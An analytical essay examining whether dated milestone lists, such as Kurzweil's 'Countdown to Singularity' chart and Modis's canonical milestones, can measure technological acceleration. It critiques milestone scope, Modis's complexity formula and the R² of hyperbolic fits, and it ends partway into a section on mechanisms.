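# Whether milestones of very different scope can be placed on one timeline to measure technological acceleration

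## The argument from a timeline of milestones

Accelerating change is the hypothesis that technology, and on some accounts life as a whole, develops faster and faster. In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity" in human history. Some writers support the hypothesis by tracking one quantity over time, such as the price of computation or the output of the world economy. Others list milestones, events they consider major steps, then date them and compare the gaps between them. If the gaps shrink towards the present, they conclude that change has sped up. That inference depends partly on whether events as different as the first reptiles and the first personal computers can count as equal entries in one list.

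A well-known timeline of this kind is "Countdown to Singularity", a chart that the American inventor Ray Kurzweil (2005) published in *The Singularity Is Near*. It plots the years from each event to the next against the years before the present. Its twenty-two labelled points begin with life, eukaryotic cells and multicellular organisms, the Cambrian explosion of animal body plans, reptiles, mammals, primates, apes and early humans. They continue with spoken language, *Homo sapiens*, art and early cities, agriculture, writing and the wheel, city-states, printing and the experimental method, the industrial revolution, the telephone with electricity and radio, the computer, and the personal computer. The points descend from upper left to lower right in what Kurzweil calls "a reasonably straight line".

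In the caption, Kurzweil compares the two-billion-year gap between the origin of life and "cells" (meaning eukaryotic cells, which have a nucleus) with the fourteen-year gap between the personal computer and the World Wide Web. The later gap is about 140 million times shorter. The Web marks the end of the personal computer's gap, but nobody can plot the Web itself until the next milestone arrives. Modis (2025), in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, made artificial intelligence the latest of fourteen milestones and likewise has no measured value for it until there is a fifteenth.

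### Intervals, ages and logarithmic axes

Each point on the chart combines a milestone's age and its interval. The age is the time between the milestone and the chart's reference date, usually the present. The interval is the time from the milestone to the next one on the list. Ages grow as time passes, but intervals change only if somebody adds or removes an event or corrects a date.

A second set of dates comes from the physicist Theodore Modis (2002), who combined thirteen lists of major events into 28 dated clusters, which he called canonical milestones, in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*. Kurzweil reprinted them as a chart, and *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* (Korotayev, 2018) lists 27 of the dates, from the origin of the Milky Way to the internet. Agriculture has an age of 11,000 years and the next milestone, the wheel and writing, an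 age of 4,907, so agriculture's interval is 6,093 years. The industrial revolution has an age of 225 years and modern physics an age of 100, so the industrial revolution's interval is 125 years.

Ordinary axes cannot display such a range legibly. If four billion years fill a chart one metre wide, the five thousand years since the invention of writing take up about a thousandth of a millimetre. Kurzweil prints a version with an ordinary horizontal axis, and nearly all the human events pile up at its right-hand edge. A logarithmic axis gives equal room to equal ratios, so the stretch from 10 to 100 years is as wide as the stretch from 100 million to a billion. Kurzweil also uses a log-log chart, in which both axes are logarithmic, and each runs from ten billion years down to ten. The present cannot be plotted on this chart because a logarithmic scale has no zero.

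A straight line descending at 45 degrees on this chart means that the interval is a fixed share of the age. Modis's dates fit this pattern fairly closely. The interval is 55 per cent of the age for agriculture, 56 per cent for the industrial revolution and 57 per cent for the first multicellular life, which appeared a billion years ago. Over the whole series the share varies from about a third to nine tenths, but this spread looks small on a chart covering nine powers of ten.

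Dividing one by the number of years between two milestones gives a rate per year. An interval of 14 years, for example, gives 0.07 milestones a year, or about seven a century. Korotayev faults Kurzweil for not converting his intervals to rates, as the Russian physicist Alexander Panov did with his own list of milestones. Plots of intervals and rates are mirror images, but a plot of rates makes it much easier to see what kind of growth the dates describe.

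### Exponential, hyperbolic and logistic growth

Three growth curves recur in the debate. In exponential growth, a quantity increases by a constant factor in each equal period and stays finite at every date. In hyperbolic growth, the quantity is inversely proportional to the time left before a fixed date, at which the formula becomes infinite. Mathematicians call such a date a singularity. Logistic growth follows an S-shaped curve that starts out much like an exponential, is fastest at the midpoint, then slows towards a ceiling. All three curves in the table start at 1.

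| Year | Exponential (doubles every 20 years) | Hyperbolic (120 divided by the years left to year 120) | Logistic (ceiling 33, midpoint at year 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 20 | 2 | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| 40 | 4 | 1.5 | 3.7 |
| 60 | 8 | 2 | 6.6 |
| 80 | 16 | 3 | 11 |
| 100 | 32 | 6 | 16.5 |
| 119 | 62 | 120 | 21.7 |
| 120 | 64 | infinite | 22 |
| 160 | 256 | no value | 29.3 |

The hyperbola is the slowest of the three for most of the period, but its doublings take 60 years, then 30, then 15, each taking half as long as the last, so infinitely many occur before year 120. The logistic and exponential columns are hard to tell apart at year 20, so early data are little help in determining whether a ceiling exists.

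Kurzweil calls the acceleration on his chart exponential. Korotayev objects that an exponential has no singularity and that the milestone dates fit a hyperbola. In his fit to Modis's dates, the number of milestones per year is roughly 2 divided by the years left until 2029, or one per century around 1829 and one per thousand years around AD 29. A rough calculation supports Korotayev. Kurzweil writes that the rate of fundamental technical change is "right now doubling every decade". If that doubling time had held for the two centuries before the Web, the interval between milestones at the start of that period would have been about fifteen million years, but in Modis's list it is 125 years. The doubling time must therefore have shortened, and Kurzweil says elsewhere that growth rates can also grow exponentially.

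Part of the disagreement is over whether the horizontal axis counts events or years. In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber arranged milestones in human history since the spread from Africa so that each interval is half as long as the one before, and he describes the intervals as declining exponentially. That is right if one counts by event, but in calendar years the same series is hyperbolic, because the halved intervals add up to a finite total and infinitely many events would have to occur before his limit, the year 2040.

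The word "singularity" also causes confusion. Kurzweil uses it to mean a future period in which technological change is so rapid and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly. He says growth rates would be enormous but finite, so his Singularity does not require a formula that becomes infinite.

### Five premises

To get from the chart to a forecast one needs five premises:

1. The milestones are comparable in size.
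2. Whoever drew up the list did not choose events in a way that favours recent ones.
3. The intervals shrink regularly.
4. A process in the world produces this regularity, rather than the way people remember, group or plot events.
5. The process will continue.

Milestones need to be comparable in size because each one counts as a single step. If progress were steady but a list divided early progress into steps of a thousand years and late progress into steps of ten, the intervals would shrink a hundredfold without any acceleration. Kurzweil's labels may have this problem. Several name successively smaller biological groups, from mammals through primates, the superfamily Hominoidea, the family Hominidae and the genus *Homo* to *Homo sapiens* and *Homo sapiens sapiens*. Each group is part of the one before, so the events get narrower as they approach the present. Kurzweil also gives the computer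 and the personal computer separate points but puts eukaryotic cells and multicellular organisms under one label, where Modis has two milestones a billion years apart. Unequal size can also hide acceleration. "Telephone, electricity, radio" is one point for three technologies, and if recent entries generally cover more than old ones, the chart understates the acceleration.

A list could contain only events of equal size and still mislead by leaving out most of the old ones. If one great event happened every century, and a historian recorded all of them for the last five hundred years but only one in ten before that, the intervals on the list would fall from a thousand years to a hundred when the record improved. Kurzweil concedes that the Countdown chart reflects his own view of the key developments, and he responds to this concern with fifteen lists from various observers and reference books.

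The shrinking of the intervals is the least doubtful part of the argument, at least as a description of the dates on the lists. Modis's 27 dates give 26 intervals, and each is shorter than the one before except the 84 million years from the first flowering plants to the first primates, which follows an interval of 71 million. The intervals shrink unevenly, though. The interval after the first stone tools is about 1.6 million years and the next is 230,000, a drop by a factor of seven, whereas the last two are 50 and 45 years.

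Kurzweil attributes the pattern to what he calls the law of accelerating returns, in which evolution creates a capability and then uses it to build the next stage. For example, DNA made brains possible, and brains made technology. Modis similarly proposes that a complex organism creates a niche for more complexity around it. Either mechanism could shorten the wait for the next step. The chart alone cannot confirm either one, because the same line would appear if people's records of the past became sparser further back in time at a suitable rate.

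A hyperbolic trend can end even when it describes a real process. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues showed that world population since the year 1 had followed a hyperbola that would become infinite on 13 November 2026. The fit was excellent, and according to Korotayev it stayed good until the early 1970s. Population growth then departed from the curve. *Tickling the Dragon's Tail of Complexity*, an article on what might follow such a departure, uses this precedent to argue that the hyperbolic trend in milestones will not continue either.

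### What each conclusion needs

The weakest conclusion is that the events on a given list get closer together towards the present. This requires only that the dates are correct and the intervals shrink, so even someone who thinks the list is worthless as a measure of progress can accept it.

To conclude that progress has accelerated, one must also assume that the milestones are comparable in size and fairly selected. The intervals between them do not have to shrink along a straight line, and the conclusion implies nothing about the future. Other evidence may still support acceleration, so showing that a list is biased removes one piece of evidence but does not show that progress is steady.

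A law of acceleration is a stronger claim, because it requires that the regularity be real and that a process in the world produce it. A forecast also requires that process to continue. Reading the date of a mathematical singularity off the milestones requires all of this and a formula that becomes infinite at a finite date, which an exponential does not. Kurzweil sets his own date, 2045, in a later chapter on computing capacity, so it does not rest on the Countdown chart alone.

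### The main positions

Kurzweil accepts all five premises. He expects acceleration to continue until intelligence has saturated the matter and energy in our part of the universe, after which intelligence would spread outward.

Modis treats his milestones as about equally important and accepts that they have come closer together, but he fits an S-curve to the trend. In 2002 he put the curve's midpoint at about 1990. In his 2025 paper he puts the maximum of complexity around the present and predicts that milestones of the same importance will come further apart from now on.

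Panov's list, compiled from entirely different sources than Modis's, yields almost the same hyperbola, with a singularity in 2027 instead of 2029. Korotayev takes the agreement as evidence of a real regularity, but he thinks the date marks a turning point after which the pace of change will slow. Nazaretyan (2017), in *Mega-History and the Twenty-First Century Singularity Puzzle*, draws on separate Australian, Russian and American calculations and also expects a crucial turn in global development, around the middle of the century.

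Critics of the method doubt that the trend it extends is real. Schmidhuber, one of these critics, presents a converging timeline of his own but then asks whether such lists merely reflect how people and societies' history books allocate memory to the past, giving the last few generations about as much room as the many centuries before them.

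## When two milestones count as the same size

The first premise is that the milestones on a timeline are comparable in size. A milestone's size, or scope, can mean the number of separate advances it includes, the time they took or how much they changed. A milestone is often large by one of these measures and small by another. The transistor and agriculture, for example, are each listed as one milestone. John Bardeen and Walter Brattain built the first transistor at Bell Labs within a few weeks in late 1947, and it went on to change almost every machine that handles information. Agriculture took thousands of years and consisted of many advances, as people in several parts of the world domesticated different plants and animals.

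### What one name can cover

In *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, Modis (2024) reprinted his 28 canonical milestones with the main events in each cluster. Some entries list one event, such as the emergence of *Homo sapiens*. The Cambrian entry lists eight: the Cambrian explosion, invertebrates, vertebrates, the arrival of plants on land, and the first trees, reptiles, insects and amphibians. Modis adds that the clusters contain other events he does not mention.

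The entries differ just as much in the time they cover. One entry, "first mammals, first birds, first dinosaurs, first use of tools", is dated 210 million years before 2000. In the list that Modis took from the American Museum of Natural History, dinosaurs appear 230 million years ago and birds 140 million years ago. The 90 million years between them is longer than the 80 million years between the entry's date and the next milestone, the first flowering plants. The mention of tools is harder to explain, because the oldest entry for tools in the thirteen lists that Modis combined is 2.6 million years old, and the first stone tools have their own milestone at 2.2 million. The phrase may be a mistake, or Modis may have meant tool use by other animals.

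The size of the events' effects is the hardest part to compare. A single milestone, dated 1,440 years before 2000, combines the invention of zero and decimals, the fall of Rome and the Muslim conquests. There is no obvious common unit for measuring the effects of all three.

Shrinking intervals between milestones indicate faster progress only if the milestones represent comparable amounts of change. The number of advances in each milestone also matters, because an author can add or remove points by splitting or grouping advances. The time they took matters because a process lasting 90 million years has no single date, so the intervals on both sides of it depend on which moment the author picks.

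### Splitting and grouping

The Countdown chart, available in the Kurzweil Library's *The Six Epochs*, plots the telephone, electricity and radio as a single point, which is easy to split into three. Alexander Graham Bell patented the telephone in 1876, Thomas Edison opened a public power station in New York in 1882, and Guglielmo Marconi sent his first radio signals in 1895. The new intervals are 6 and 13 years, both shorter than the 14 years Kurzweil counts from the personal computer to the World Wide Web.

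Kurzweil gives no years for these points. His source notes, *Chart Countdown to Singularity*, end with an encyclopedia of science and technology and the Computer History Museum's timeline, again without years. Counting from the Altair 8800 (1975) to Tim Berners-Lee's proposal for the Web (1989) gives 14 years, as does counting from the Apple II (1977) to the Web's public release (1991). The table below uses 1975 and 1989, and dates the computer to 1946, when the public first saw the electronic computer ENIAC.

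| How the six events are grouped | Intervals in years |
|---|---|
| Telephone, power and radio together; computer and personal computer apart (Kurzweil's grouping) | 70, 29, 14 |
| All six apart | 6, 13, 51, 29, 14 |
| Telephone, power and radio apart; computer and personal computer together | 6, 13, 51, 43 |
| Both groups together | 70, 43 |

All four rows cover the same 113 years. The intervals shrink fastest in Kurzweil's grouping, where each is less than half as long as the one before. When the telephone, the power station and radio each get their own point, the first interval is the shortest and the longest is in the middle.

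The fully split version isn't necessarily correct either. "Electricity" could equally mean Alessandro Volta's battery of 1800, in which case the split gives intervals of 76 and 19 years. Somebody could also argue that the telephone, the power station and radio together changed about as much as the personal computer did alone. We can't tell from these six events whether progress sped up between 1876 and 1989, because the answer depends on how we group them.

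Older entries can be split just as easily. The chart has one point for the industrial revolution, but a chronology headed Kurzweil Technologies has separate entries for an English silk mill of 1719, which may have been the first factory, and John Kay's flying shuttle of 1733, which made weaving faster. These two entries are 14 years apart, the same gap as between the personal computer and the Web.

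Modis's milestones are sensitive to the same choices. His own list of 25 events, one of the thirteen he combined, includes gunpowder at 675 years ago, but gunpowder is not among the named events in the canonical list. In that list, the Renaissance comes 901 years after zero and decimals, and the next milestone comes 316 years later. Adding gunpowder as a separate milestone splits the 901 years into 765 and 136, so the intervals become 765, 136 and 316 years and no longer shrink at each step.

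Modis has also regrouped events. The 2024 list dates the invention of agriculture to 19,200 years before 2000 and "techniques for starting fire, first cities" to 11,000, which is close to the date other versions give for agriculture. *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity* (Modis, 2026) combines agriculture and the first cities into one milestone at 10,070 years. As a result, the interval after rock art, the preceding milestone, grows from 16,600 years to almost 30,000.

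Scope would have to vary far more than this to produce the whole trend. In the 2024 list, the intervals fall from 2,470 years for the wheel and writing to 45 for the cluster with DNA and the transistor, about 55-fold in six steps. If progress had been steady over that time, each milestone would have to represent about half as much change as the one before it, and the last a fifty-fifth as much as the wheel and writing. That is hard to believe of a cluster that includes nuclear energy and the Second World War, which is a reasonable point in the chart's favour. Random differences in size would also do little harm, since they would scatter the points around the trend without tilting it. But if recent milestones were systematically narrower than old ones, the chart would exaggerate the acceleration, and ruling that out requires some way to measure a milestone's size.

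### Importance as complexity times duration

Modis proposed one in 2002. He wanted to know, for example, how much complexity the Cambrian explosion added compared with human speech. He began by defining a milestone's importance:

importance = complexity added × time to the next milestone

Modis reasons that a milestone matters more the larger the jump in complexity it makes and the longer the system then survives unchanged. The idea of long unchanged periods comes from punctuated equilibrium, a theory that the palaeontologists Niles Eldredge and Stephen Jay Gould proposed in 1972. In this theory, species stay much the same for long stretches and change in short bursts. Modis extends the pattern from fossils to everything between the Big Bang and the internet, but his own sources list many events inside the supposedly quiet intervals, such as the Mongol invasions and the crusades between the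 invention of zero and the Renaissance.

Next comes the equal-importance assumption. If every milestone on the list has the same importance, *I*, the definition can be rearranged:

complexity added = *I* ÷ interval

The units are arbitrary, so the formula gives only ratios. In *Potential Nested Accelerating Returns Logistic Growth in Big History*, LePoire says the method assumes that the events are equally important and that an event's complexity is its importance divided by the time to the next event. The method needs both assumptions, and Modis supports the second mainly by calling it intuitively obvious.

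Assuming milestones are equally important is different from assuming they are equal in size in the ordinary sense. A plain count treats each milestone as an equal step, so if the intervals become 100 times shorter, progress per year becomes 100 times faster. In Modis's scheme, each step also becomes 100 times larger, because the complexity added rises as the interval shrinks. The same dates then imply a 10,000-fold rise in complexity added per year.

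### Why the result is circular

Modis's equation relates a milestone's importance, the complexity it adds and the interval before the next milestone, but he observes only the interval. He assumes that every milestone is equally important and calculates complexity from the other two quantities, so no set of dates could conflict with his equation. Ohm's law, by contrast, can be tested because an engineer can measure voltage, current and resistance separately. Under Modis's assumption, an event followed by a 10-year interval adds 100 times the complexity of one followed by a 1,000-year interval, whatever the two events were.

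The table applies the formula to some milestones in the 2024 list, with the cluster containing the origin of life set to 1.

| Milestone | Interval in years | Complexity added |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of life, solar system and Earth | 1.9 billion | 1 |
| Cambrian explosion, land plants, first reptiles | 220 million | 9 |
| Asteroid collision, mass extinction, first primates | 26.5 million | 72 |
| Wheel, writing | 2,470 | 770,000 |
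| Zero and decimals, fall of Rome, Muslim conquests | 901 | 2.1 million |
| Industrial revolution, political revolutions | 123 | 15 million |
| DNA, transistor, nuclear energy, Second World War | 45 | 42 million |

Each figure in the last column is 1.9 billion divided by the interval, rounded. The calculation doesn't use the names of the milestones. If the entry for the industrial revolution named only a minor invention, such as the top hat, it would still have added 15 million times as much complexity as the origin of life. The formula also can't produce a loss, because every interval is a positive number. A mass extinction and the fall of Rome both come out as additions, though they look like losses of complexity.

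Panov plots the same reciprocal. Korotayev notes that Panov labels the axis "Frequency of the phase transitions per year", using "phase transitions" to mean milestones. With that label, Panov claims only to show the rate of listed events, not how much each one added.

Modis's complexity figures also can't be used to test his idea that complexity leads to more complexity, because he calculates them from the timing of the milestones, which the idea is meant to explain. A test would need a measure of complexity that doesn't depend on that timing.

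The complexity assigned to a milestone changes with later events. Modis dates the Internet milestone to 1995, and his method had put the next one in 2033, an interval of 38 years. He later decided that the next milestone was artificial intelligence and that it had arrived in 2023, which shortened the interval to 28 years. This raised the Internet's added complexity by about 36 per cent without any new information about the Internet. Modis reports the rise in his 2025 paper as a direct consequence of the formula.

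His estimates for artificial intelligence have also changed. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Complexity*, Modis (2023) expected it to add somewhat less complexity than the Internet, and two years later he expected slightly more. He read both estimates off a fitted curve. If people later agreed that the next milestone came in 2030, artificial intelligence would have added four times as much complexity as the Internet.

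### How far the defences work

Modis offered equal importance only as a first approximation, and he gave reasons for thinking it a good one. He wrote in 2002 that some milestones would naturally be more important than others, and he warned that the confidence levels for his fitted curves leave out the error from treating them as equal.

He argues that if a list contains only the most important events, their importance is comparable by definition, because the average is high and the spread around it is small. But the spread at the top depends on what is being measured. The ten tallest people in a country differ by a few centimetres, while the ten richest can differ many times over. Choosing only the most important events sets a minimum importance but no maximum, and without a measure of importance, nobody can tell whether milestones vary as little as those heights or as much as those fortunes.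 In 2026, Modis similarly defends the assumption by writing that each milestone was transformative enough to make them all "broadly comparable in civilizational weight". That is a good reason to think none of them is trivial, but it does not limit how much more important the largest could be than the others.

Modis also uses the Pareto rule, or 80/20 rule, to answer the objection that any short list leaves out many important events. This rule of thumb holds that a fifth of the causes produce four fifths of the effect. If the top fifth of milestones account for 80 per cent of all complexity, the omissions matter less. The answer works only if complexity has that distribution, and nobody has measured it.

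The rule is also weak support for treating the milestones as equally important, because it usually describes quantities whose largest values are themselves very unequal. The same split appears again within the top fifth. If the importance of 125 milestones followed the rule, the top 25 would have 80 per cent of the total importance and the top 5 would have 64 per cent. Each of those five would be, on average, 16 times as important as each of the other 20 in the top 25.

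The thirteen lists also contain different numbers of events for the same period. Suppose one list has a single milestone in a thousand years and another adds a second one halfway through. If every event has the same importance, *I*, the shorter list gives *I*/1,000 and the longer list gives two lots of *I*/500, which is four times as much complexity for the same stretch of history. Modis therefore normalises the lists so that each gives the same total over the same period. In the example, each event on the longer list ends up with a quarter of the importance of the event on the shorter one.

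Normalising makes lists of different lengths easier to compare, and this is the most successful of his defences, but it doesn't correct for unequal entries within a list. A single scaling factor leaves the ratio between any two intervals on a list unchanged, so if the author described recent history in finer detail than ancient history, the normalised list is skewed in the same way.

In 2025 Modis checked his results in another way. He collected 128 events since the domestication of fire and picked out 56 "major" ones, those with at least two mentions in the data. The curve for the 56 was almost the same as the curve for all 128. He explains that the major events already strongly influence the dates of the full set, so the two results are not independent. He also assumed both times that the events were equally important, so the comparison cannot show whether that assumption is safe.

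One of the rules in the 2002 paper even conflicts with it. If several events share a date, Modis writes, the importance of the milestone is the sum of theirs. In the 2024 list the mid-twentieth-century milestone names six events (the structure of DNA, the transistor, nuclear energy, the Second World War, the Cold War and Sputnik), while the latest milestone names two, the Internet and the sequencing of the human genome. Here is what happens if each named event has an importance of 1, compared with the usual method, in which each milestone does:

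| Milestone | Interval in years | Complexity with equal milestones | Complexity with equal events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-twentieth century | 45 | 0.022 | 0.13 |
| Internet, human genome | 28 | 0.036 | 0.07 |

Added complexity rises by more than half if milestones are treated as equal, but falls by nearly half if events are. Counting names is a crude way to measure importance, especially as the list is incomplete, so the second result is not evidence that complexity has passed its peak. But it does show that the recent end of the timeline depends heavily on the assumption that milestones are equal. An error by a factor of three barely shows in a range of 42 million to one, but it matters for Modis's claim that complexity is near its maximum. The six most recent milestones largely determine his curve, so errors of that size could move the peak or remove it.

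### The search for an independent measure

It would be easy to check whether two milestones are equally important if anyone could measure their complexity directly. Modis doubts that anyone can, and he quotes a passage from *Out of Control* (1994) in which Kevin Kelly asked whether a cucumber is more complex than a Cadillac, a meadow more complex than a mammal's brain, or a zebra more complex than a national economy. Kelly knew of three or four mathematical definitions of complexity but found none broadly useful for such questions. He had hoped to find a practical measure in two 1992 books, both called *Complexity*, but neither author attempted a usable definition.

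Complexity has many definitions. Modis mentions a 1995 essay in which the journalist John Horgan listed 31 of them. The physicists Murray Gell-Mann and Seth Lloyd later proposed another, effective complexity. As Kelly explains in The Technium, it starts from the shortest code that describes a structure, sets aside the random part and measures the regularities that remain. By this measure, a string of random letters has low complexity because it has no regularities, even though it needs a long description.

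Such measures work best for systems that researchers can describe completely. Modis cites a study in which Scott Aaronson, Sean Carroll and Lauren Ouellette calculated the complexity of a simulated cup of coffee as the cream mixes in. The complexity is low at the start, when the cream sits on top, highest while the swirls are forming, and low again once the mixture is uniform. To do the same for writing or the steam engine, a researcher would need equally detailed and complete descriptions of human society before and after the invention, which nobody has. In his 2026 paper, Modis states that there is no universal definition of complexity and no direct method of measuring it, and he calls his milestones a heuristic indicator.

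His 2025 data contain a rough alternative, the number of entries in each cluster. Events that many people mention are presumably more important than those few mention. By this standard the milestones are unequal. The cluster around modern physics has 19 of the 128 entries, about twice the average for fourteen milestones. A count of mentions is at least independent of the intervals, but it measures how readily people think of an event, which depends on their specialty and on how recent the event is as well as on how much change it caused.

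Energy is a more physical candidate, and unlike market prices and economic output, it can be measured in the same unit for a cell and a city. LePoire lists eighteen transitions, from the first clumping of matter under gravity to the information age, and describes how energy use changed at each. For example, fire made more of the energy in food available, and fossil fuels supplied industry. He gives no figures for these changes. But an energy scale would give a high value to the steam engine and almost none to the invention of zero, so anyone who adopted it would already have decided which kinds of achievement count.

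## What a chart with logarithmic axes shows by construction

Even if every milestone on a list represented the same amount of change, the argument would still depend on the third and fourth premises, that the intervals shrink regularly and that a process in the world makes them do so. The usual evidence for these premises is the straight line on Kurzweil's log-log chart and the close fit of a hyperbola to the dates. Both follow from a single property of the lists, that each milestone's age is roughly a fixed fraction of the age of the one before.

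### From a constant ratio to a hyperbola

Take a list in which each age is the previous age divided by a fixed number, *r*. The milestone after one of age *A* has age *A*/*r*, so

interval = *A* − *A*/*r* = *A* × (1 − 1/*r*)

The rate of milestones is one divided by the interval:

rate = *C* / *A*, where *C* = *r* / (*r* − 1)

If the ages halve at each step, *r* is 2 and *C* is also 2:

| Age in years | Interval in years | Milestones per year | Rate × age |
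|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 500 | 0.002 | 2 |
| 500 | 250 | 0.004 | 2 |
| 250 | 125 | 0.008 | 2 |
| 125 | 62.5 | 0.016 | 2 |

The last row assumes a further milestone 62.5 years ago.

The first formula gives a straight line on a log-log chart, because the logarithm of the interval is the logarithm of the age plus a constant. The second formula is a hyperbola. If the author counts ages back from a date *t**, an event in year *t* has age *t** − *t*, so the rate is *C*/(*t** − *t*), which becomes infinite at *t**. This derivation doesn't depend on anything about technology or evolution, so it works equally well for dates that someone produces by repeatedly halving a number.

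The same history gives different values of the constant *C* depending on how finely the author divides it. Adding one milestone between each pair in the halving list, so that *r* falls to about 1.41, raises *C* to 3.4. Keeping only one milestone for every tenfold drop in age lowers it to 1.1.

*C* also depends on which point in the interval each rate is assigned to. Korotayev uses the milestone that opens the interval. In the halving list, using the midpoint instead gives a *C* of 1.5, and using the end gives 1. He mentions in a footnote that when Alexey Fomin used midpoints for Panov's list, *C* came out closer to 1 than to 2. So the difference between the fitted curve's numerator of 2 and the 1 in the textbook hyperbola, 1/*x*, doesn't mean much.

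### What the axes force, and what they don't

Evenly spaced events produce a flat line on a log-log chart. For example, ten events with ages of 10, 9, 8 and so on down to 1 year are separated by intervals of one year, so the line is flat. The objection that the chart's logarithmic axes would turn any list into a straight descending line is therefore too strong.

An exponential speed-up also gives a curve on a log-log chart. Suppose the interval between milestones is one year now and doubles for every 20 years further back. It is then 32 years at an age of 100, 1.4 years at an age of 10 and 1.04 years at an age of 1, so the points fall steeply on the left and level off on the right. The points form a 45-degree line only if the ages shrink by a steady ratio throughout, and in most conceivable lists they don't.

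However, an interval can never be longer than the age of the milestone that begins it, because it appears on the chart only once the next milestone has happened. A milestone from ten years ago cannot have a fifty-year interval. Every point therefore lies on or below the diagonal where interval equals age, and the recent end of the chart has to be low whatever the pace of change. A recent slowdown is also hard to see, because the latest milestone has no point until another follows it.

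The number of events then fixes how far below the diagonal the points lie on average. The 27-item version of Modis's canonical milestones goes from an age of ten billion years to an age of five years in 26 steps, so the ages must fall by an average factor of about 2.3 per step, whatever the events are. Any list that goes from the galaxy to the internet will have a similar average factor if it is short enough to read and has entries from every era.

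The axes don't ensure that this condition holds. If 27 events came at equal intervals over ten billion years, they would be about 370 million years apart, and none would be human. The listed events instead cover each tenfold stretch of time about equally, which needs an explanation. The pattern could come from history itself or from how people write lists.

### Korotayev's case for a real regularity

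Korotayev thinks it is a fact about history. Unrounded, his fit to Modis's dates is

rate = 2.054 / (2029 − *t*)

He first let the exponent on the time remaining vary, but it was so close to 1, at 1.003, that he dropped it. The fitted line accounts for 99.9% of the variation in the data (R² = 0.999). By the formula above, a *C* of 2.054 corresponds to an *r* of about 1.95, so the ages, counted from 2029, roughly halve at each step.

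Modis's dates also support his point that the curve is not an exponential, because the doubling time keeps falling. The rate of milestones doubled about every 415 million years between the first multicellular life and the Cambrian cluster, about every 1,100 years between the wheel and the industrial revolution, and about every 120 years between the industrial revolution and the mid-twentieth century. On a chart with an ordinary time axis and a logarithmic rate axis, an exponential is a straight line, but the rates calculated from these dates curve sharply upwards.

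Korotayev's main argument is that Modis's list closely matches Panov's. The best-fitting hyperbola for Panov's list is 1.886/(2027 − *t*), with an exponent of 1.01 before rounding and an R² of 0.9991. Modis worked in Geneva and Panov in Moscow, and both told Korotayev that they hadn't known of each other's work. Modis used works in English by Western scientists, while 18 of Panov's 30 references were Russian works and another nine were Russian translations.

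The two lists also contain different events. Modis has 27 and Panov 20, and only the origin of life has more or less the same name and date in both. Between 400 million and 150,000 years ago, Modis has ten milestones and Panov seven, and the two sets hardly correspond. Korotayev writes that he had serious doubts about the choice and dating of the events, and began to take the lists seriously only when he saw how similar the two equations were.

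The lists are independent, which rules out copying. But their disagreement about events is a problem for his conclusion. If evolution really moved in distinct jumps at regular ratios, two careful observers should find many of the same jumps. Modis and Panov agree on the curve but not on the events, which we would also expect if each had covered the same span with a couple of dozen well-spaced entries. Both lists go back at least to the origin of life and end in the 1990s, so their average ratios were unlikely to differ much.

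The end dates match closely for a similar reason. In a list whose intervals shrink by a constant ratio *r*, the singularity comes after the latest milestone by the last interval divided by *r* − 1, which is about one more interval when *r* is near 2. The last interval is 45 years in Modis's list and 41 in Panov's, so the singularity for a list that ends in the 1990s falls in the first half of this century.

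Korotayev also points to the hyperbola in world population before the 1970s, which had nearly the same end date. Population is better evidence, because demographers estimate it without deciding what counts as a milestone. It supports the claim that something in human history did accelerate. He attributes the matching end dates largely to coincidence.

But he does see a deeper link in Fomin's finding that population grew about 2.8-fold between successive milestones on Panov's list, while the intervals shrank by a similar factor. This match adds less than it seems to, because any two hyperbolas with the same end date will show it. If population is inversely proportional to the time left before 2027, it must grow 2.8-fold whenever that time shrinks 2.8-fold.

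### Why an R² of 0.999 is weak evidence

An R² of 0.999 is mostly a result of how the chart is built. One axis shows the age of a milestone, and the other shows the interval, or its reciprocal. The interval is the age multiplied by some fraction. In Modis's list, counting from 2029, the ages vary by a factor of more than 100 million, while the fraction varies only between about 0.34 and 0.75. Almost all the variation on the second axis therefore comes from age, and any line fitted to the points will account for nearly all of it.

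A calculation made for this report shows that R² can be high without any regular process. It assumes 28 events placed at random along a logarithmic time axis from the Big Bang to five years ago, so that an event is as likely to fall between 100 and 200 years ago as between 100 and 200 million years ago. Each interval between events is then the age of the earlier event multiplied by a random fraction. In natural logarithms, the ages have a variance of about 39 and the fractions add about 1.1, so the expected R² is about 39 ÷ (39 + 1.1), or 0.97. Yet a typical interval misses the fitted line by a factor of nearly three, and about one interval in three is longer than the one before it.

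Modis's dates are much more regular than this. Recomputing the fit from the printed dates reproduces Korotayev's R² of 0.9989, and a typical interval differs from the fitted line by only about 20 per cent. The unexplained variation is about a twenty-fifth of what random placement would leave, so chance is a poor explanation for the even spacing. A steady process could produce it, but so could a compiler who avoids listing two events close together, or the way Modis pooled neighbouring events from different lists into single milestones, and R² can't be used to tell which of these explanations is right.

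The fit also cannot determine the date of the singularity. The same recalculation gives an R² of 0.999 with ages counted from 2000 and 0.998 with ages counted from 2100. Adding a century to an age of 200,000 years changes almost nothing, so only the last half-dozen milestones help determine the date.

Modis (2006), in *The Singularity Myth*, objected for a different reason to the R² values that Kurzweil prints on his exponential fits as a sign of quality. Modis drew steeply rising points beside an almost horizontal line and noted that the correlation between them was a perfect 1.000, although the line clearly fit the points very badly. Correlation ignores differences in slope and level, so two straight trends always correlate perfectly.

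His example doesn't apply to Korotayev's result, because a least-squares fit first adjusts the slope and level of the line to the data. But his remedy is good for both cases. He recommends looking at how far the data fall from the line, for instance by adding up the squared distances or, better, by comparing the distances with the uncertainty in the data. For milestones, this would require error bars on the dates of events such as the "domestication of fire", and also on the decision to list them at all.

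### A mechanism that would give the same curve

The fourth premise would be stronger if we knew what process makes the ratio constant. In *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*, Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2025) propose that new things come from combining old ones. They build on biologist Stuart Kauffman's theory of the adjacent possible, in which the next possible innovations are those one step away from what already exists.

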